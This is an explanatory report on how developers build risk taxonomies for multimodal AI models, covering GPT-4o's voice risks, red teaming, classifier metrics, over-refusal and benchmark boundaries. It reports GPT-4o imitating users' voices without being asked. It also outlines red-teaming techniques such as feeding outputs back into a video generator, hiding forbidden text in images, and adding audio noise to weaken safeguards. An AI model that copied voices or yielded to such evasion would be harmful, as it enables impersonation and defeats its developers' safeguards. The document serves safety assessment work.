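# Risk taxonomies for pre-deployment assessment of multimodal AI models

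## What a risk taxonomy for a multimodal model contains

A risk taxonomy is a list of the harms a product could cause, sorted into categories, with a definition of each category and a statement of how the product should behave when a case falls under it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models draw up such lists before they release a model. Testers use the list to decide which failures to look for, and trainers use it to decide which behaviour to teach. For a model that handles only text, the entries are mostly kinds of writing, such as harassment or instructions for making a weapon. A model that also handles sound and pictures needs more entries. For example, a fraudster could use it to speak a harmless sentence in the voice of somebody's daughter, or a user could give it a recording and ask it to identify the speaker.

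A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, speech, still images or video, and a multimodal model takes in or produces more than one. Input and output bring separate risks. A model that takes in speech might identify the speaker, while a model that produces speech might impersonate someone. OpenAI's GPT-4o both takes in and produces speech. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it accepts any mixture of text, audio, images and video, and can answer in text, audio or images.

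### Chains of models and single networks

Older voice assistants chain separate models together. One model transcribes the user's speech, a text model writes a reply to the transcript, and a third model turns the reply into sound. ChatGPT's first voice mode worked this way. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement, explains that the text model lost a lot of information. It couldn't detect tone of voice, background noise or the presence of several speakers, and it couldn't laugh or sing. For example, "I'm fine" produces the same transcript whether the user sighs it or says it brightly. Replies were also slow, taking 5.4 seconds on average with GPT-4 as the text model.

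GPT-4o replaced the three models with a single neural network, which OpenAI trained on text, images and sound together. The network responds to audio with audio without producing a transcript in between, and the average response time fell to about a third of a second.

The transcript had been useful for safety, though, because only words could pass through it and a developer could inspect all of them. The third model, which produced the speech, normally used only the voices its makers had given it. A single network is not restricted to passing on words or to using preset voices.

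GPT-4o can speak in a voice nobody chose because of how it generates audio. It is autoregressive, meaning that it builds its output piece by piece and predicts each piece from everything that came before. To predict recorded speech well, it has presumably learned that a speaker's voice stays the same. OpenAI uses this by supplying a sample of the approved voice in the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, and it trained the model to reply in that voice. But the user's speech is also part of the conversation, so the model's next stretch of audio could match the user's voice instead.

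In testing, GPT‑4o occasionally imitated the user's voice. The web edition of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* includes a recording in which the model exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short or inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or the noise of a moving car. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer outside OpenAI, inferred from the number of countermeasures in the card that the underlying model is "capable of producing almost any voice imaginable". His inference fits the way the model works.

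A single network can learn other abilities in the same way, without anyone designing them. Audio carries a speaker's accent, cues to their age and the tune of a song, so the network can learn to recognize these too. A developer can predict most of what a chain of separate models will do by listing its parts, but has to test a single network to find out.

The newest systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) presents voice models that take in sound while producing it and choose many times a second whether to speak, pause or keep listening. They pass harder questions to a separate, stronger model in the background and bring its answer into the conversation. A taxonomy for such a product has to cover both models, because the safety of a spoken answer may depend on the training of a model that never handled the audio.

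### The parts of an entry

A usable entry has five parts: a description of the harm, a boundary, the behaviour wanted from the model, a mitigation and a test. To illustrate, suppose a developer is about to release a model that can process video, and someone on the team worries that thieves will use it to learn other people's PINs. The team calls this category "code reading".

The description of the harm states who does what to whom, because a label such as "privacy risk" alone doesn't give testers a specific scenario to try. For example, someone films a stranger entering a PIN at a cash machine, uploads the clip and asks which keys the stranger pressed. The model works out the digits from the hand movements, and the person who filmed the clip then steals the card and empties the account.

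The boundary separates requests that belong to the category from similar but harmless ones. This category includes working out any PIN or password from a person's hand movements, but not reading the digits on a shop receipt or explaining how a keypad works. A harder case is a man who has forgotten the code to his own shed but can still type it from muscle memory, and who films himself doing so. The model cannot check that the shed is his, so the developer has to decide whether the category covers requests like his. This team includes them, knowing that the product will sometimes refuse an honest person.

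The team describes the wanted behaviour in detail. The model should decline to give the digits, say why in a sentence, offer to explain how to reset a code, and keep answering other questions about the clip. If the team wrote only "refuse", trainers might teach the model to reject every clip that shows a keypad.

To mitigate the risk, the team trains the model on examples of the response it wants and adds a separate program that blocks any reply containing four to eight digits in a row when the clip shows a hand on a keypad. The team then tests with clips and questions from both sides of the boundary and counts the errors in both directions. A vague boundary becomes apparent during this test, because two people marking the same answer will disagree about whether it was right.

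OpenAI arranged most of its GPT-4o entries under the headings risk description, risk mitigation and evaluation. The first two also cover the boundary and the desired behaviour.

### System cards, red teaming and two levels of mitigation

Outsiders usually see a taxonomy in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's risks, mitigations and test results at release. The GPT-4o card is dated August 8, 2024. OpenAI had launched the model in May with text and image input and text output only, holding back spoken output while it worked on safety. OpenAI rates catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, in a separate part of the card and on a separate scale, so they do not appear among the voice categories. The developer writes the card, and many of the tests are its own, so readers learn what it measured but can seldom repeat the measurement. OpenAI now publishes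 such cards routinely. Its index of them, *Deployment safety*, has recent entries for a voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, and an image model, ChatGPT Images 2.6.

Some categories come from a developer's expectations and others from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. OpenAI used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, and the test in the taxonomy entry is meant to measure how often it happens.

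Mitigations come at two levels. A model-level mitigation changes the model's own behaviour through training, for example by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Developers mostly do this in post-training, when they show the model examples of good responses after it has learned from its bulk data. They can also remove harmful material from the bulk data beforehand, but OpenAI found that filtering alone could not deal with harms that depend on context, and most of its effective mitigation came later.

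A system-level mitigation is a safeguard around the model. The most common kind is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs or outputs into categories, here usually allowed and not allowed. The digit-blocking program in the keypad example is a classifier.

The two levels have different weaknesses. Training applies in every product that uses the model, but a persistent user may prompt the model into ignoring it. Users cannot get around a classifier this way, but it protects only the products in which the developer has installed it and can check only the material it receives. OpenAI's moderation classifier for GPT-4o worked on text, so the company had to transcribe speech before the classifier could check it. This restored the transcript as a checkpoint, but the classifier still could not detect anything in the audio other than words.

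Speech also leaves less time for safety checks, because a voice product may start talking before they finish, while a text product can hold a reply back until they are done. OpenAI therefore ran its classifier for unapproved voices while GPT-4o was generating the audio, so that it could cut the output off partway. When the safeguards described in OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) detect unsafe content, they can steer the reply, interrupt it with a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen or end the call. For the same card, red teamers tested the model with all the system-level safeguards switched off, which shows how much the training achieves without them.

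### Precision, recall and over-refusal

A safeguard can err by missing a harmful case or by blocking a harmless one. Suppose the keypad team runs its classifier on 1,000 test requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a safeguard catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually harmful, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a request that the product should have served. It happened to 30 of the 900 harmless requests, or about 3.3%.

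Neither recall nor precision means much alone. A classifier that flagged every request would have perfect recall but only 10% precision. If it flagged only a single blatant case, its precision would be perfect and its recall 1%. Accuracy, the share of all requests classified correctly, is an even worse guide, since a program that never flagged anything would score 90% on this test.

Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are, and developers' test sets usually contain a much higher share of them than real traffic does. If the same classifier screens 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it still catches 90 of those. But at the same 3.3% false positive rate, it also stops 3,330 harmless requests, and precision falls from 75% to under 3%. A precision figure in a system card therefore needs a description of the test set.

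Over-refusal can come from either level of mitigation. OpenAI measures it in the model by checking whether the model refuses benign requests, and also uses the term for calls that the voice classifier cuts off without good reason.

### The GPT-4o list of August 2024

OpenAI summarised its voice risks in six categories. The table below sorts each category's mitigations by level. Ungrounded inference is a claim about a person that the audio cannot support, such as how intelligent a speaker is. Sensitive trait attribution is a claim that the audio could plausibly support, such as what accent a speaker has.

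| Category | Model-level mitigation | System-level mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized voice generation (speech in a voice the developer has not approved) | Training on replies in the approved voice | Preset voices only; a classifier that detects any other voice |
| Speaker identification (naming a person from the sound of their voice) | Training to refuse, while still naming the source of a famous quotation | None listed |
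| Copyrighted content | Training to refuse | Text filters adapted to audio; filters that block music; an instruction not to sing in the first limited release |
| Ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution | Training to refuse the former and to give a hedged answer to the latter | None listed |
| Disallowed content in audio | Refusals already trained for text | Moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's speech and the model's |
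| Erotic and violent speech | None listed | Moderation classifier on transcripts of the user's speech |

The list builds on OpenAI's earlier cards for GPT-4 and for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It concentrates on speech because OpenAI found no risks in text and vision beyond those the two cards had described. Newer voice models have since replaced GPT-4o's. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* lists GPT-Live-1.1 as the current model and December 11, 2026 as the retirement date for the older voice options.

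Some of the risks arise only with the single network, because the old chain of models could not copy a user's voice, recognise a speaker, sing a protected song or judge an accent by ear. Other risks predate it, because the old chain could already read forbidden instructions or an erotic story aloud. OpenAI gave erotic and violent speech its own row because it thought such material might be more evocative or harmful when spoken than when written. It therefore set a stricter rule for speech than for text.

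The table also has gaps. For speaker identification and for inferences about a person, OpenAI listed no classifier to back up the refusal training, so if a user gets past the refusal, no dedicated check would catch the model's answer. OpenAI called the list illustrative and non-exhaustive. The table omits the risk that the model might serve people less well because of their accents, though the card gives that risk a full entry elsewhere, with a mitigation and a test.

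## Finding the risks that a new modality brings

A team has to think of a harm before it can write an entry such as "code reading". Developers of text models can draw on a long record of past problems, but the record for a new modality is much shorter. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks that developers list for their models with real incidents. In its 2024 data, text made up 70 to 80% of inputs and outputs, and most of the listed risks concerned text. A team that starts from existing lists therefore tends to miss risks specific to sound or video.

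Few developers publish a fixed method for this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two prominent approaches: threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a model and how, and starting from a taxonomy of known risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reviews the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. These mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but no systematic way of finding hazards. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, though, and system cards reveal more about how developers look for ordinary ones. The following steps combine the practice in those cards with hazard analysis from engineering:

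1. List every channel through which the product takes something in or puts something out.
2. For each new pairing of an input with an output, ask what people could now do with it and what could go wrong.
3. Compare the product with the last release, including abilities that have merely improved.
4. Give the model to red teamers and let them explore.
5. Study how people have used earlier products and what harm came of it.

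### A grid for a voice assistant with a camera

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that reads and writes text. The next version will run on phones and have a microphone, a camera and a synthetic voice. The team draws a grid with inputs down the side and outputs across the top, then writes one risk in each new cell to get started.

| Input | Output: text on the screen | Output: speech |
|---|---|---|
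| Typed text | Already in the old product | A fraudster types a script and records the assistant reading it as a voicemail from a bank |
| Microphone | A manager plays a call from an anonymous whistleblower and asks who is speaking | The assistant answers in the voice of the person talking to it |
| Camera | A stalker shows the assistant a photo of his ex-partner's new street and asks where it is | A blind woman asks what dose is on a medicine label, and the assistant reads out the wrong number |
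| Microphone and camera together | Someone films the next table in a café and gets a transcript, with lip movements filling in the words the microphone missed | During a row, a man films his wife and asks the assistant to announce whether she is lying |

The form of the output often changes the harm, even when the input stays the same. A blind user who hears a dose read aloud can't check it against the label, as a sighted user might. And a judgment about whether someone is lying does more damage when the assistant says it aloud to both the user and that person.

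Most of these cells describe misuse, but in the medicine and copied-voice cases nobody intends harm, and a team that considers only malicious users will overlook such cases. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report*, on a model that generates video with sound, divides content risks into deliberate misuse and failures during innocent use. Its example of the second is a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore.

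One line per cell is too vague to test. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting each area of testing with a hypothesis that answers the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) records each hazard in more detail, in a row with separate fields including the trigger event, the users, the assets at stake and the potential effects. In the café case, the trigger is a user filming strangers, the asset is a private conversation, and the people harmed are bystanders who may never have used the product. The analyst then scores each hazard and rescores it after every round of mitigation.

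The grid has two weaknesses. First, a single channel can carry several kinds of information. A microphone picks up words, the speaker's voice and background sounds. One task in *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for speech models, keeps the adult speaker and the request the same but adds a child's voice in the background. The model should adapt its answer to the child. A team could catch this by splitting the microphone row into words, voice and background.

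Second, the grid treats each exchange as a single step, although users can feed an output back in. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the company's first video generator, reports that red teamers fed their most worrying video into the next attempt and so produced prohibited content that no single prompt would have given them. They also found that the editing tools could turn harmless uploads into prohibited videos.

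### Reasoning from abilities to risks

In March 2025, OpenAI let GPT-4o generate images within ChatGPT. Its earlier DALL·E image generators were separate diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The new generator was part of GPT-4o itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) lists three abilities that brought new risks:

- **Image-to-image transformation.** The model can take one or more images and produce a related or altered one, so a user can upload a photograph of a classmate instead of describing her.
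- **Photorealism.** Some outputs look like photographs, so people may take them as evidence that something happened.
- **Instruction following.** The model can follow detailed instructions and draw legible text and diagrams, so it could produce a labelled plan as well as a picture.

OpenAI considered these abilities "alone and in new combinations", and the combinations matter. A model that can both edit images and make them photorealistic can produce a false photograph of the classmate. With editing alone it might produce only a cartoon of her, and with photorealism alone, a convincing picture of nobody in particular. OpenAI's own examples were altered photographs that harm the people in them, and schematics and instructions for making weapons.

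The addendum covers what OpenAI calls marginal risks, which are the risks a new ability adds beyond those that existing models and tools already pose. An assessment of marginal risk therefore depends on what the developer compares the model with. OpenAI compared the new generator with its own earlier ones. Google also compared Veo 3 with other people's tools. It found that Veo 3 could turn a still image into a quite good deepfake, but that dedicated deepfake tools did better and gave more control, especially over speech. Comparing a model only with the last release can miss a large risk that builds up over a series of small steps, none of which looks serious by itself.

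Existing abilities that have improved need checking too. OpenAI ran no catastrophic-risk tests for its 2025 image generator beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o. A year later it released ChatGPT Images 2.0, which had more world knowledge and rendered dense text and fine detail better. For OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) on that model, testers tried to make it draw infographics that could help a novice produce dangerous substances such as biotoxins. A bioweapons expert judged that a few of the results were accurate enough to potentially help. The 2025 generator could already draw diagrams, and this risk came from drawing them more accurately. The check will need repeating, since OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that infographics have become more accurate still.

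Developers sometimes respond to a risk in one cell of the grid by temporarily restricting that capability. The model described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. It can also edit a video to change what the people in the video say. Google restricted this ability at release while it worked out how to offer it safely.

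### GPT-4o's red teaming

This reasoning finds only the risks people can imagine, so developers also ask people to explore the model. Unlike this exploration, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with a score, measures harms its makers already had in mind. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, draw the same distinction from their work at Microsoft and regard human testers as crucial.

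OpenAI asked more than 100 outside testers to explore what GPT-4o could do, assess new risks and try to break the safeguards as the company developed them. The testers came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and reported expertise in fields including chemistry, law, child safety, linguistics, biometrics and steganography (hiding messages inside other data). They worked in four phases from early March 2024, about two months before the text version came out, to late June.

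| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Inputs | Outputs | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions still in development | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety mitigations | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single and multiple exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions and release candidates, with improved mitigations | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Multiple exchanges |
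| 4 | 65 | Final candidates | Audio, video | Audio | Multiple exchanges in real time |

The four groups add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase. Testers reached the model through an internal tool in the first three phases. In the last, they used Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken mode, in the iPhone app, as a customer would. That phase was also the first to include video and real-time conversation, so testers had the least time with the channels closest to the finished product.

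The testers covered these topics:

- prohibited content, such as illegal erotic material, violence and self-harm
- misinformation and disinformation
- bias
- ungrounded inferences and sensitive trait attribution
- private information, geolocation and the identification of people
- the perception of emotions, and users treating the model as human
- fraud and impersonation
- copyright
- scientific capabilities
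- behaviour in different languages

OpenAI already knew about deliberate impersonation from Voice Engine, its earlier speech-generation model. Someone might upload a clip of a particular person and ask GPT-4o to speak in that person's voice. Testing revealed a less obvious risk, that the model can imitate the user's own voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues cite this as their example of red teaming discovering a new risk. A team filling in the grid before GPT-4o would probably have written only "a user asks for a copied voice" in the cell for microphone and speech.

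After a red-teaming campaign, the developer must work out whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, it must write a new policy or change the behaviour it wants from the model. The copied voice was an awkward case because a user who hears the model copy their voice has not been defrauded, although the same ability could help a fraudster. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI also treated it as a matter of user experience, because the assistant should use only its preset voice. The recordings helped the company build its mitigations and tests for unapproved voices.

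Testing revealed other problems that a list of forbidden topics would not have suggested. OpenAI saw anecdotal evidence that the safeguards weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or full of echoes, or when someone interrupted the model. The model sometimes spoke a foreign language with a non-native accent. Some early users, including red teamers and OpenAI staff, spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and one said "This is our last day together."

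### GPT-Live's red teaming

OpenAI used internal and external testers for GPT-Live, its July 2026 voice models, and they worked in several languages. They started with a version that had no safety training, then did two more rounds as the training progressed. The system-level safeguards were off in all three rounds.

Testing a version without post-training helps testers find risks because refusals can hide an ability. If a model declines to name a speaker, testers can't easily tell whether it would have recognised the voice. Without refusals, they can see what the model does by default. OpenAI used its early findings to decide which risks needed the most work. However, Ahmad and colleagues note that models without post-training tend to be harder to use and less helpful, so testers may underestimate what the finished model can do.

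The topics included childlike voices, impersonation, speaker identification, sensitive traits, self-harm, emotional reliance, scams and manipulation, and audio perturbations, which are changes to the sound itself, such as noise and echoes. Audio perturbations and emotional reliance seem to have come from the 2024 testing. For GPT-4o, the evidence about noise and echoes had been anecdotal, and the worry about emotional reliance had been based on a few remarks by early users. By 2026, testers set out to examine both. The GPT-4o list had no separate entry for childlike voices.

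The GPT-Live card does not give the number of testers, languages or countries, so outsiders cannot compare the scale of the two efforts. Google's reporting is also uneven. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says the company's Content Adversarial Red Team, which uses unstructured testing to look for unexpected risks in text, audio, images and video, ran more than 350 exercises in 2025. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) names only the general types of evaluation and does not give the number of testers or list the topics.

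That card also shows why it matters whether a developer classifies a finding as a safety risk or a quality limitation. Google reports that its live translator may change voice after a long pause, or stay on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. It lists these problems under known limitations, alongside background noise. OpenAI made unapproved voices a separate risk category. The faults the two companies describe may differ in cause and potential harm, but developers may never test a fault for safety if they list it as a quality problem.

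### Learning from real use

Users do things that testers don't think of. For GPT-Live, OpenAI built tests from recordings of Advanced Voice Mode, with users' permission, and chose cases that the older models had handled less than ideally. It also wrote artificial prompts, based on its safety policies, that could cover rare dangers. The real conversations were often longer and more ambiguous than these prompts, and some users kept trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

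A developer can also collect such evidence by releasing a product to a small group first. In the nine months before Sora's launch, more than 300 users in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests. OpenAI learned from this early use about unnecessary restrictions as well as risks. Artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than ChatGPT allows, and visible watermarks got in the way of their work. After a launch, Google looks for patterns in its logs, asks users for feedback and follows reports on social media.

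Logs miss much of the harm because it happens after the output has left the product. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) builds a taxonomy of harms from speech generators by studying real incidents. Some involved swatting, in which an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to send police to a school, a hospital or somebody's home. The victims never used the speech generator, and the developer's record of the request might contain only a few sentences of ordinary-looking text. Incident reports do cover such harms, but only after someone has been hurt, and they can't cover an ability that no earlier product had.

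### How the search fails

Testers are few and are not typical users. Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and 65 testers hold 50 conversations each. The chance that at least one tester encounters it is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,250, or about 28%. If the public then holds a million conversations a day, the failure will happen about 100 times daily. More testers would help, but only if they resemble the people affected. An expert who spends an afternoon trying to trick a voice assistant will learn little about what happens to a lonely person who talks to it every night for months.

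*Reality Check* (2025) proposes supplementing expert red teaming in two ways. Members of the public can try to break a system under controlled conditions, and field testing can show whether the weaknesses they find also appear in regular use. Automation can produce more attempts, but not necessarily more varied ones. For example, OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator with thousands of artificial conversations generated from its existing policies. These tested each policy more thoroughly than people could, but were unlikely to include a harm that no policy mentioned.

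Red teaming also often starts late. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 participants described it as starting after the software had been built, and 4 as starting just before public release. At that stage a developer can still add a filter or switch off a feature, but may have no time to retrain the model. The study also describes a gap between the risks users need protection from and those red teams are in a position to find, and links it to how organisations divide the work.

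The earlier testers get access, the more the version they test differs from the one customers get. Ahmad and colleagues compare several kinds of access. Testing a model without mitigations reveals the underlying risks, but some findings will be out of date by release. Even a late version with all its safeguards may lack the monitoring and account bans that protect the live product. Only tests on the live product are fully realistic, but the public is already using it by then.

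GPT-4o's testing had this problem in several forms. Most phases used an internal tool instead of the app. When OpenAI published the card, outside testers were still testing the version for software developers, who can build the model into products with different instructions and safeguards. The risks in the card also centred on ChatGPT, so a developer who put the same model into a toy or a telephone helpline would have had to draw a new grid.

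## Defining the categories and the behaviour wanted in each

The team now has to sort the cases from its search, such as the café transcript and the copied voice, into categories, and there are several ways to do this. One case might involve a man who photographs a stranger on a train, uploads the picture to a video generator and asks for a clip in which she says something sexual.

| Divide by | Where the request goes | What the heading leaves out |
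|---|---|---|
| Content | Sexual content | The woman is real and has not agreed. An invented character could say the same words. |
| Ability | Animating a photograph and giving it a voice | The words he puts in her mouth. A clip of her saying "happy birthday" goes in the same place. |
| Person harmed | Someone other than the user | What the product did to her. The people overheard in the café go here too, though they need a different safeguard. |
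| Modality | Image and text in, video with sound out | The harm. An innocent holiday clip takes the same route. |
| Intent | Harassment, blackmail or a joke, depending on the man | The effect on her, which may be the same in all three cases. |

Trainers need risks classified by content because they teach the model what to refuse. Engineers need them classified by modality because it determines what their classifiers can detect. A text filter will catch the sexual words in the script, but an image filter will detect only an ordinary portrait in the upload. Intent makes a poor main heading because users don't have to reveal it.

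The choice of category can also decide whether the woman gets any protection. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops tests for AI. Two of its 12 hazard categories, sexual content and specialized advice, are "contextual", so a company can switch them off for a product where such content does no harm. An adult entertainment app might reasonably switch off sexual content. If its developer had filed the train request only under that category, the woman would lose her protection along with the ban on erotica.

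OpenAI's risk list for GPT-4o defines some categories by ability, such as unauthorized voice generation and speaker identification, and others by content, such as erotic and violent speech. An erotic story read in a copied voice therefore fits two categories. But a list based on content alone would have no category for the recording in which GPT-4o said "No!" in a tester's voice, because the word was harmless.

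### Sorting by how the harm arises

Kim, An and colleagues (2026), in *KSAFE-MM*, a Korean safety benchmark for models that take in images and text, object to sorting by topic. An older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, has 13 topics, and two of them, economic harm and fraud, both cover financial damage. Kim and colleagues instead use 11 categories in three domains, based on how the harm comes about:

- **Content safety.** The output itself does the harm, however people use it. The categories are hate and unfairness, violence, sexual content, and self-harm.
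- **Socio-economic risks.** The harm depends on how people use or trust the output. The categories are political and religious neutrality, sensitive uses such as medical advice, and anthropomorphism, which here means claims that an AI has feelings, consciousness or a body.
- **Legal and rights-related risks.** The output breaks a law or violates somebody's rights. The categories are privacy, illegal or unethical behaviour, copyright, and weaponization.

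The categories still overlap for the train request, where the clip is sexual content and also violates the woman's rights, even though Kim and colleagues write that this structure eliminates overlap. The structure is better at exposing gaps. For instance, MM-SafetyBench had no heading for anthropomorphism, a risk that is more pressing with a voice that laughs and sighs.

Changing a taxonomy later also takes work. To move the MM-SafetyBench questions into the new categories, the team had to divide "physical harm" among violence, self-harm and weaponization, and reviewed all 144 questions under that heading by hand.

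Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, propose a more abstract scheme. They treat a multimodal model as a communication channel and borrow a formula for how much information such a channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the channel's capacity, B its bandwidth, S the signal strength and N the noise strength. If B is 1 and the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, the capacity is 4. If an attacker adds noise until the signal is only 3 times as strong, the capacity halves to 2.

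In a model, the signal is the meaningful information in the input, and noise is anything that distorts it. Changing an image's pixels slightly to mislead the model adds noise. Printing a forbidden request inside a picture weakens the signal, because the model may be less likely to detect the harm there than in typed text. Bandwidth is how freely information passes between the model, other AI agents and outside applications, and a developer can restrict it as a defence. On this basis, Sun and colleagues sort 42 attacks on models and 31 on the systems around them by the flow of information each one targets.

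The formula is only an analogy, since Sun and colleagues do not measure S or N for the attacks they sort. It also fits some attacks badly. They write that all the adversaries' goals reduce the channel's capacity, yet they describe extracting private training data as an attack that raises the signal-to-noise ratio. And if the man on the train types his request plainly and the model obliges, the channel has worked perfectly. The scheme applies only if he tries to trick the model, for example by hiding the sexual words in the image. It could help testers organise the methods they try, but they would still need a list of harms.

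### Writing the boundary

Ghosh and colleagues define each hazard by contrasting acceptable and unacceptable responses. For most crimes, a response may describe the crime but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images, lists what a model "should not" and "can" produce in each category. For graphic violence, a model should not show vivid injuries for shock, but it can show them neutrally where medical teaching needs them. The "can" list is included to discourage over-refusal.

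For the train request, the developer of the video generator might write this entry:

- **Definition.** A clip in which a real, recognisable adult appears to say or do something sexual that they did not say or do. The user's claim that the person consented makes no difference, because the model cannot check it.
- **Inside the boundary.** The clip the man asked for, and one in which a colleague reads a suggestive script with no explicit words.
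- **Outside the boundary.** The stranger saying "happy birthday", which belongs to a separate category for likenesses. A love scene read by an invented character. A request for help from a woman who has found such a clip of herself and wants a website to remove it.
- **Hard case.** An adult performer uploads her own photograph. The team decides to refuse, knowing that it will turn away some honest customers.
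- **Wanted response.** Decline to animate the photograph, say why in a sentence, and offer an invented character if the script meets the rules on sexual content.
- **Overlap.** When a request also counts as sexual content, this entry's rule applies, even in an adult version of the product.

In this category, the model should combine a refusal with a transformation, in which it produces a safer version of what the user asked for. A model can also hedge, by giving a warning with its answer or stating how uncertain it is, or it can comply. OpenAI needed both refusals and hedges for voices, because GPT-4o had to decline some inferences about a speaker and qualify others.

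A rule that requires a disclaimer should specify what the disclaimer must achieve. Under the rules that Ghosh and colleagues set for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a response passes if it contains a disclaimer anywhere, and annotators do not check whether the advice is true. This test is quick to apply and gives consistent results, but an answer that gives the wrong dose and then recommends seeing a doctor would pass. A developer whose users hear the dose read aloud would need a separate rule on accuracy.

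Developers also have to write down when the model should comply. *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, adds a "borderline" class between safe and unsafe for questions that touch on a harmful subject without aiming to cause harm, such as asking what period a violent historical photograph is from. The model should answer these helpfully but with caution.

The study labels the image, the text and the combination separately for each of its 8,187 image-text pairs. For example, a picture of a rooftop is safe, and so is the sentence "I've always wondered what falling feels like", but together they suggest that someone is thinking of suicide. The image, the text and the combination each get one of three labels, so 27 patterns are possible, of which 17 occurred. Annotators applying a boundary for a multimodal product therefore have to be told to judge the combination,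 because the picture could pass the rules for images and the sentence could pass the rules for text.

Some cases fit two categories. Uni-SafeBench, another benchmark for models that interpret and generate images, uses tie-breaking rules for these (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*). Instructions for a crime count as illegal activity, for example, while a simple depiction of a fight counts as blood and violence. Ghosh and colleagues instead tell annotators not to choose, since a response fails if it is unacceptable under any category.

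Their rule is enough for deciding whether to block an answer. A team also needs tie-breakers if it wants to count failures in each category or send each one to the right specialist. It needs to know, too, which response takes priority when one category calls for a hedge and another for a refusal.

### Testing a definition with annotators

A team can measure how clear a definition is by counting how often two people reach the same verdict when they apply it. For example, two annotators could mark the same 100 clips against the entry for the train request.

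| | Second annotator: violates | Second annotator: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: violates | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| First annotator: acceptable | 5 | 50 | 55 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

They agree on 80 clips, but they would have agreed on many of these by chance. If each had marked clips at random while keeping the same totals, both would have chosen "violates" for 45% × 35% of the clips and "acceptable" for 55% × 65%, which comes to 51.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (80 − 51.5) / (100 − 51.5) = 0.59. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

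The disagreements are more useful to the team than the score. Of the 20 clips the annotators disagree on, 15 were marked as violations only by the first annotator, so that person is reading the definition more broadly. The team finds that most of the 15 are cartoons of real people. The definition uses the word "recognisable" but doesn't specify whether a drawing counts, so the team adds a sentence to include drawings and gives both annotators 100 new clips. They now agree on 92 and mark 43 and 41 clips as violations, which gives a kappa of 0.84.

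Kappa can mislead when almost every case has the same answer. Three Korean researchers from outside the project checked 110 items from Kim and colleagues' benchmark, including whether each was in the right category. They agreed on the categories 92.7% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17. Nearly all the labels were right, and two people who each mark 95% of items "correct" will agree on about 90% of them by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, was 0.92. A team that wants to test a boundary should include plenty of cases close to it, since easy cases show little about where people think it lies.

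The same researchers found it harder to agree on whether an item was harmful. They agreed 73.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.26 and an AC1 of 0.60.

Agreement also depends on what annotators can see. Peng and colleagues had three experts judge each output twice, with and without the user's request. Average kappa was 0.85 with the request and 0.74 without it. For edited images judged without the request, it fell to 0.63, because an edit can be slight and its purpose unclear. The train request has the same problem, since an annotator who saw only the finished clip could not tell whether the woman was real. The entry therefore needs to require that annotators also see the uploaded photograph and the request.

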